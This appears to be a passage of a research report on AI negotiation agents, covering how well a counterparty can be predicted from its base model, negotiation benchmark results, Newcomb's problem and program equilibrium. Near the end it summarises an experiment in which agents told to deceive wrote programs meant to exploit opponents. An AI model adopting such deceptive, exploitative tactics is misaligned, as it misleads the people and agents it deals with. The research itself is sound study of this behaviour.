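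Two copies of a model with the same prompt can reach different views because each writes its own reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject, then answer a question about probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variance in the answers to a given case. Predictions were usually worse, sometimes substantially, when the evidence came from a copy that had reasoned separately. The seller's agent normally keeps its reasoning private, so a buyer's copy has to reason separately. The buyer can run her copy many times to estimate how often each view comes up, but she can't determine which one the seller's agent has reached.

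The experiments also gave the predictor an advantage that a buyer lacks, because every prompt about a patient contained the same facts about that patient. In a car sale, the relevant facts include the seller's private instructions, which the buyer would have to guess when questioning her copy of the model. Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions and left longer interactions to future work.

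### Whether knowing the counterparty pays

Even an accurate forecast is valuable only if the buyer's agent can use it to get a better deal. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling agents what the other side wanted. The agents negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some negotiations, one or both agents got a list that ranked the other side's priorities as critical, important or flexible.

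Each condition had 100 negotiations. The results are on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the best possible deal for the side being scored.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's average result | Seller's average result | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
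| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The buyer gained only 0.016 from knowing the seller's priorities, which is well within chance. When only the seller had the information, the buyer did better by 0.069 and the seller did worse by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it is less certain.

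The averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, because the published standard errors are too small to include the failures. If each failure counts as 0, informing the seller lowers the seller's average from about 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's at about 0.56. The information then looks worse for the seller and no longer helps the buyer. But the failure rate is uncertain, because only 5% failed, rather than 13%, in another 100 negotiations with apparently the same setup and no information on either side.

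The agents had understood the information but used it badly. In their private reasoning, they identified the other side's main priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return. A seller that knows the buyer cares about the interior could charge more for the buyer's choice. Yet the final price differed by less than $1,000 on average between deals where the seller gave way on the interior and deals where the buyer did.

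The first price proposed predicted the final price much better than how much price mattered to either side. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This made individual offers look more strategic but did not make the deals more efficient. When both agents were informed, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%.

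These figures come from negotiations in which one model, Qwen3-235B, played both sides. Another model might use the information better. But the untrained grocery buyers in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study didn't benefit from knowing the seller's reservation price either.

### Inference, uncertainty and control

An agent can fall short of the best possible result because it misreads the other side, some facts remain hidden, or it acts badly on what it knows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a test called TERMS-Bench to separate these causes. Thirteen models negotiated a price with a scripted counterparty. A program chose the counterparty's offers based on a hidden reservation price, urgency level and bargaining stance, and GPT-5.2 only put the program's decisions into words.

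Because Zhang and colleagues wrote the program, they could calculate how an ideal player would bargain against it. They compared this player with each agent under three conditions. In the first, the agent had to infer the hidden facts from prices and messages. In the second, it also got the exact probabilities of those facts, given everything that had happened so far. In the third, it got the facts themselves. If U is the average gain in each condition, the shortfall splits into three parts:

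U(ideal) − U(unaided) = [U(probabilities) − U(unaided)] + [U(facts) − U(probabilities)] + [U(ideal) − U(facts)].

The parts are called inference, uncertainty and control. The table gives the results for four agents. Some of the shares are what remains after subtracting the published ones from 100%.

| Agent | Gain relative to the ideal player | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
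| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 66% | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22% | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Opus 4.7's uncertainty share exceeds 100% because the agent beat the calculated ideal once it knew the hidden facts. The agent could do this because the calculation was approximate. GPT-4o-mini's inference share is negative because it did slightly worse with the exact probabilities than without them. Even when it knew the hidden facts, it recovered almost none of its shortfall.

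The second condition is a good guide to how much a simulation could help. A buyer could run her copy of the base model under every plausible set of seller's instructions and check which ones would have produced the messages she has received. At best, this would give her exact probabilities for the seller's hidden instructions. In TERMS-Bench, giving such probabilities to these four agents closed at most 18% of the gap. Learning the facts themselves helped the three stronger agents far more, but a copy of the base model doesn't contain the seller's reservation price.

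Agents also failed to make good use of hints in the counterparty's language. All 13 earned less, by 0.9% to 6.3% of the surplus, when the messages gave informative clues about the counterparty's stance than when they did not. Zhang and colleagues found that friendly messages led agents to concede too much. Grok 4.20 estimated the hidden facts most accurately but ranked ninth for the share of the surplus it won.

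Other results from the same test give more reason to think that an agent's base model helps predict its behaviour. Each model had a recognisable way of bargaining, such as opening high and holding firm or quickly accepting a compromise. These styles varied much less between the six kinds of scripted counterparty than between models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the invented prices with ones based on Amazon products, the ranking of eleven models by surplus stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But every agent had the same basic instructions and ran at a temperature of zero, so the styles might not persist when a deployer gives an agent its own bargaining instructions.

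The ideal player's earnings also show that a forecast can be used more profitably than these agents used it. Zhang and colleagues describe its strategy as the best given the probabilities of the hidden facts and the program's rules. If it was not told the facts, it had no better information about them than the agents in the second condition, but it earned considerably more by calculating which offer would pay best.

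A buyer could do something similar by having ordinary software choose her offers from simulation results, instead of passing a forecast to her agent. Suppose the Camry is worth $22,000 to her and she can make one final offer. Her simulated seller accepts $18,500 in 20% of runs, $19,500 in 60% and $20,500 in 90%. These offers would gain her $700, $1,500 and $1,350 on average, so the software would offer $19,500. TERMS-Bench can't show how well this would work against a real agent, because its ideal player knew the counterparty's rules exactly, whereas the buyer's percentages depend on a prompt she guessed.

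## How accurate a prediction can be, and how accurate it must be

Suppose a buyer has an exact copy of the seller's base model, can run it as often as she likes, and knows how common every possible system prompt is among sellers. She still doesn't know which prompt this seller wrote, and she can't predict the random draws in his agent's reply. Both limit her accuracy, however good her simulation is. How accurate she needs to be depends on how she plans to use the forecast.

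### The highest possible accuracy

Let q(a | p) be the probability that the model makes choice a under prompt p. Someone who knows the prompt should predict the likeliest choice under it. Over all the prompts that sellers write, the best possible accuracy is

accuracy with model and prompt = average over p of [largest q(a | p)].

Someone who knows only the model has to make the same prediction for every seller. Her best prediction is the choice with the highest average probability:

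accuracy with the model alone = largest, over all choices a, of [average over p of q(a | p)].

Someone who knows only an agent's base model can't predict its choices more accurately, on average, than someone who also knows its prompt. The first person has to predict the same choice for every agent, and under each prompt that choice is at most as likely as the most likely one, which the second person would predict. Their average accuracies are equal only if one choice is at least as likely as any other under every prompt.

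An example with invented numbers shows how much less accurate a prediction can be without the agent's prompt. A seller's reservation price is equally likely to be $50 or $70. If it is $50, his agent accepts an offer of $60 with probability 0.95. If it is $70, the agent accepts by mistake with probability 0.05. A buyer who has read the prompt knows the reservation price and predicts the agent's choice correctly 95% of the time. A buyer who knows only the base model expects half of all agents to accept, so she is right 50% of the time.

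The agent's messages can close part of the gap. Suppose an agent with a $70 limit opens with a high ask 80% of the time, and one with a $50 limit does so 30% of the time. Suppose also that the ask helps the buyer predict the agent's answer only by giving evidence about the limit.

| Opening ask | How often it occurs | Best prediction for the $60 offer | How often that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
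| High | 55% | Reject | 70.5% |
| Low | 45% | Accept | 75% |

Once she sees the ask, her accuracy rises to 72.5%. Before that, knowing the model did not improve her guess about this offer. But she could only learn what a high ask means by running the model under both limits, so here the model mainly helps her interpret the messages.

The limit on accuracy also depends on the offer. Both agents would almost certainly accept $90 and reject $40, so the buyer could predict those answers from the model alone. The hidden reservation price matters most for offers between $50 and $70, the ones she is most likely to be unsure about.

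If 80% of sellers had the $50 limit, predicting "accept" every time would be right 77% of the time. Seeing the ask would not improve her accuracy, because acceptance would be more likely than not after either ask, with a probability of 59% after a high ask and 89% after a low one. She could still use the ask to judge how risky the offer is.

### What a better forecast is worth

A forecast used to set a price has no minimum useful accuracy. In the earlier case where the two limits are equally common, suppose the item is worth $90 to the buyer. She can make one final offer, and either agent would accept $75 with probability 0.95.

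| What the buyer knows | Her best offer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $60 | $15.00 |
| The model and the opening ask | $60 after a low ask, $75 after a high one | $17.96 |
| The model and the reservation price | $60 if the limit is $50, $75 if it is $70 | $21.38 |

The ask is worth about $3 to her because it sometimes changes her offer. A forecast that never changed her offer would be worth nothing, however accurate.

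Predictions must meet a minimum accuracy when they affect how one agent treats the other. If a counterparty cooperates only with agents it expects to cooperate, a deployer may have a reason to make his agent cooperative, depending on how well the counterparty can predict.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have studied this question through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the player to take both.

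Suppose the prediction is right with probability R, whichever choice the player makes. The average winnings are then

closed box only: R × $1,000,000

both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000.

Taking only the closed box has the higher average payoff when the prediction accuracy, R, is above 50.05%. At 90% accuracy, players who take one box average $900,000 and players who take both average $101,000. Each figure is a conditional expectation, meaning the average among players who make that choice.

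The accuracy threshold is low because the possible prize is a thousand times the certain one. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives the general formula (1 + r) / 2, where r is the smaller amount divided by the larger. If the clear box held $100,000, the threshold would be 55%.

Nozick thought that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem were right only 60% of the time, everyone would take both boxes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, believes many people would still take one. He also argues that a predictor this good needs no exotic technology. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky gave 40 people a version of the problem after a series of other games. A simple rule based on the participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of those who took one box and 71% of those who took both. Neal points out that the rule would probably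 do worse on new people, because Shafir and Tversky chose it after seeing the same 40 people's choices.

Lewis considered simulation the best example of a predictive process. One puts a replica of a player in a replica of his situation and watches what it does. A buyer who rehearses with a copy of the seller's base model does much the same, but has to guess the prompt. Lewis argued that even a poor replica can be reliable enough to give rise to Newcomb's problem, since it need only predict slightly better than chance.

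### The threshold in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With one common set of payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each player. Each player can get a small gain by defecting, but gets a larger one only if the other player cooperates. If the players think alike, each one's choice is a rough prediction of the other's.

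Now suppose an agent faces a counterparty that tries to predict its choice, cooperates if it predicts cooperation and defects if it predicts defection. If the prediction is right with probability R for either choice, the agent's average payoffs are

cooperate: 3 × R + 0 × (1 − R) = 3R

defect: 1 × R + 5 × (1 − R) = 5 − 4R.

Cooperating has the higher average payoff when 7R is greater than 5, so the threshold is 5/7, or about 71.4%. This threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem because the gain from defecting is larger relative to the gain from being trusted. Defecting adds 1 or 2 points and being trusted adds 3 or 4, whereas Newcomb's clear box adds only a thousandth of what the closed box can hold.

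### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists judge a choice only by what it causes, and they reject both thresholds as guides to action. The $1,000,000 is either in the box or not before the player chooses, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an agent 5 instead of 3 if its counterparty has already predicted cooperation, and 1 instead of 0 if the counterparty has predicted defection. Lewis took this view and would have taken both boxes however reliable the predictor was.

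Evidential decision theorists reply that a choice should count as evidence about the prediction, because players who take one box usually leave with more money. They hold that a player should take one box whenever the prediction's accuracy is above 50.05%. Both sides agree on the average payoffs but disagree about what makes a choice rational.

Neal agrees with the causal theorists when a predictor relies on statistical patterns, but makes an exception for a predictor that simulates the player's thoughts in detail. If the simulated player can't tell that it is simulated, anyone facing the boxes might be the simulation, and the simulation's choice affects what goes in the box. Causal reasoning then favors taking one box. Neal's argument assumes that such a simulation would be conscious.

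An AI agent is far easier to copy than a person, but a copy given a guessed prompt may not receive the same text as the real agent. Suppose a buyer runs 100 rehearsals and only five use instructions like the seller's. Even if the real agent reasons that it might be one of the buyer's copies, its choice can represent the choices of at most those five. Neal's exception would therefore give a prompted agent much less reason to cooperate than it gives a perfectly simulated person.

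### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

Even someone who rejects the causal objection needs more than high accuracy. Suppose 90% of agents cooperate and the counterparty predicts cooperation every time. It is right 90% of the time, well above the 5/7 threshold. But an agent that defects gets 5 and one that cooperates gets 3, because the counterparty treats them the same.

According to Neal, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker initially misread Newcomb's problem by assuming that nearly everyone would take both boxes. A predictor could then be right about 90% of the time by predicting this for everyone, and a player who took only one box would get nothing.

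What matters is the accuracy among agents that cooperate and, separately, among those that defect. If these are C and D, an agent that cooperates averages 3C and one that defects averages 5 − 4D. Cooperating therefore pays more only if

3C + 4D > 5.

When the two accuracies are equal, this gives 5/7 again. For a counterparty that always predicts cooperation, C is 1 and D is 0, so the left side is only 3. Lewis avoided the problem in his formula by defining reliability as the average of the two conditional accuracies. A predictor that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure, however often it is right overall.

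The same distinction applies to the $60 offer. Without the opening ask, a buyer who predicts "accept" every time is right about every acceptance and wrong about every refusal. With the ask, she correctly predicts 67.5% of the acceptances and 77.5% of the refusals. If a counterparty could predict cooperation and defection that well, the left side of the condition would be 5.125, which is just high enough for cooperating agents to do better on average.

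Signals like the ask would stop working if deployers could easily fake them. A deployer who knows that counterparties trust friendly openings can tell his agent to open that way and defect later. The "Therapist 2.0" agent in the MIT competition similarly combined a warm manner with hard bargaining.

### Why the base model alone can't reward a cooperative prompt

Two high conditional accuracies are still not enough if a player knows what the prediction is based on. Neal discusses a story by other philosophers about a game show in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and her classmates openly favor taking both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her closed box is empty. The oracle may be right about 99% of contestants, but she learns nothing new about the box from her own choice.

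An agent's base model is the same kind of category, because the deployer knows which model he is using and can find out how it usually behaves. The argument below extends Neal's reasoning to agents with hidden prompts. It is original to this report and has not been published elsewhere.

Suppose half of all agents run on model A, of which 90% cooperate, and half on model B, of which 10% cooperate. A counterparty that sees only the model predicts cooperation from A and defection from B. It is right about 90% of the agents that cooperate and 90% of those that defect, well above the threshold on both measures. Assuming agents do as their prompts tell them, each deployer faces these payoffs:

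| Deployer's model | Prediction | Payoff if the prompt calls for cooperation | Payoff if the prompt calls for defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| B | Defect | 0 | 1 |

Both deployers do better by telling their agents to defect. This is because the counterparty's predictive accuracy comes from differences between models, and a deployer's prompt doesn't change which model his agent runs on.

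The result doesn't depend on these percentages. Let f be the probability that the counterparty predicts cooperation after seeing which model the agent runs on. Because the prompt is hidden, f is the same whatever the prompt contains. An agent prompted to cooperate earns 3f on average, and one prompted to defect earns 5f + (1 − f) = 1 + 4f. Defecting earns 1 + f more, which is always positive. If deployers respond to this incentive, more of them will have model A's agents defect, and counterparties that keep their records up to date will stop trusting the model.

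A more general theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) supports this conclusion. The paper studies games in which programs choose the players' moves and may have only partial information about each other, such as agents that know little more than that they share a base model family. Suppose each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other side observes. The theorem shows that disclosure then has no effect on the stable outcomes in which neither player randomizes between programs. They are exactly those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means only mutual defection. A deployer meets this condition if he can use a hidden prompt to get either choice from his model.

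An evidential decision theorist could still object when the deployer doesn't know how others use his model. If he is inclined to write a cooperative prompt, he might take that as evidence that others with the same model do so too, and that counterparties therefore trust it. Neal worked through a similar case with two equally common categories of player and a predictor known to be 70% accurate. A player who knew her own category but not how its members tended to choose should still think the prediction was 70% likely to be right, whichever choice she made. That accuracy would be enough for the evidential argument in Newcomb's problem, but slightly too low in this prisoner's dilemma. A deployer can also weaken the argument by looking up how agents on his model behave.

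Random sampling weakens the deployer's incentive to cooperate less than a hidden prompt does. Suppose the counterparty can read the prompt, but the agent follows it only 60% of the time. The best possible prediction of a single choice is then right 60% of the time, below the 5/7 threshold. But the deployer still earns 3.8 on average with a cooperative prompt, because the counterparty cooperates, and only 0.6 with a defecting prompt, because the counterparty defects. He chooses the prompt but not the random draw, so his incentive depends on whether the prediction varies with the prompt.

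### Dispositions from training

A counterparty that predicts an agent from its base model can reward behavior that comes from training, because it has a copy of the weights. Suppose a developer trains a model to cooperate 95% of the time whatever its prompt tells it to do. The counterparty can then predict the agent almost as well without the prompt as with it. If the counterparty cooperates whenever it predicts cooperation, someone who deploys this model gets an average payoff of 3.1. Someone who deploys a model that will defect on request gets at most 1, because the counterparty distrusts them.

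Deployers would then have a reason to choose the cooperative model, and its developer a reason to train it that way. The counterparty would have to be sure that it had identified the model correctly and that nobody had fine-tuned it, since a few hundred training examples changed how GPT-4o cooperated in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

Predictable cooperation can also be exploited. A counterparty that cared only about its own payoff would average 4.8 by defecting against this model and 2.85 by cooperating with it. To protect itself, the model would have to cooperate only with agents it expected to cooperate in return. Each side would then need to know how the other responds to being predicted.

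### Disclosing the whole program

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how two players can solve this problem if each submits a computer program that can read the other's. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used here, both get 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

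This works because the other side can see any change to a program, whereas someone who sees only an agent's base model can't see a change to its prompt. The objection from causal decision theory also no longer applies, because the player's choice of program causes the other program to cooperate or defect.

Tennenholtz also proved that disclosed programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which no player gets less than the others could force it down to. Suppose the buyer and seller of the Camry each submitted a program that named a price, and they traded only if the prices matched. Either could stop the deal, so programs could sustain any price from $18,000 to $22,000. Full disclosure would let them commit to a price but wouldn't determine which one.

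Tennenholtz's solution is fragile because it requires identical programs, so two versions that differ by a single space would defect against each other. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a sturdier program. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

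Another kind of program cooperates only if it can find a proof, no longer than a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight short programs, including one of this kind, would play against one another, then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. When programs had full information about each other, every population ended up cooperating under one assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, and about 96% did under another. When they had partial information, knowing more generally led to more cooperation, with some exceptions when they knew very little.

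### Language models that read each other's programs

The programs in these theories are short and follow exact rules. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such programs and write their own. They gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

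The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on strategies that made random choices. These are overall accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with the 5/7 threshold. If most of the strategies cooperate in this test, a model could score well by answering "yes" every time.

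Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other, using the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent rewrote its program over ten rounds and could read its opponent's previous program before each rewrite. All the agents ran on one model, Kimi K2, but some had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

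According to another model's ratings, agents told to deceive were the most likely to write programs meant to exploit their opponents, while agents told not to deceive mostly wrote defensive ones. A counterparty who knew only that an agent ran on Kimi K2 could not have predicted which kind it would write. But the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated which types would spread, both the deceptive and the non-deceptive agents could take over a population in the prisoner's dilemma and remain stable.

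The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round of rewriting and much less afterwards. Many became simple strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection during play. Such strategies can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when the players disclose nothing, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from reading code.

An agent that negotiates in ordinary language has no short program to disclose, so it would have to disclose its weights, system prompt, scaffold and any private notes instead. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs, which could make disclosure useful where formal proofs are impractical. But a model can only interpret what the other side discloses, and a seller has good reason to hide his prompt because it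 contains his reservation price.

He could keep the prompt private and disclose only a short program that makes the final decision, as the agents on Kimi K2 did. But if that program accepted any offer of at least $18,000, it would reveal his limit as clearly as the prompt would.
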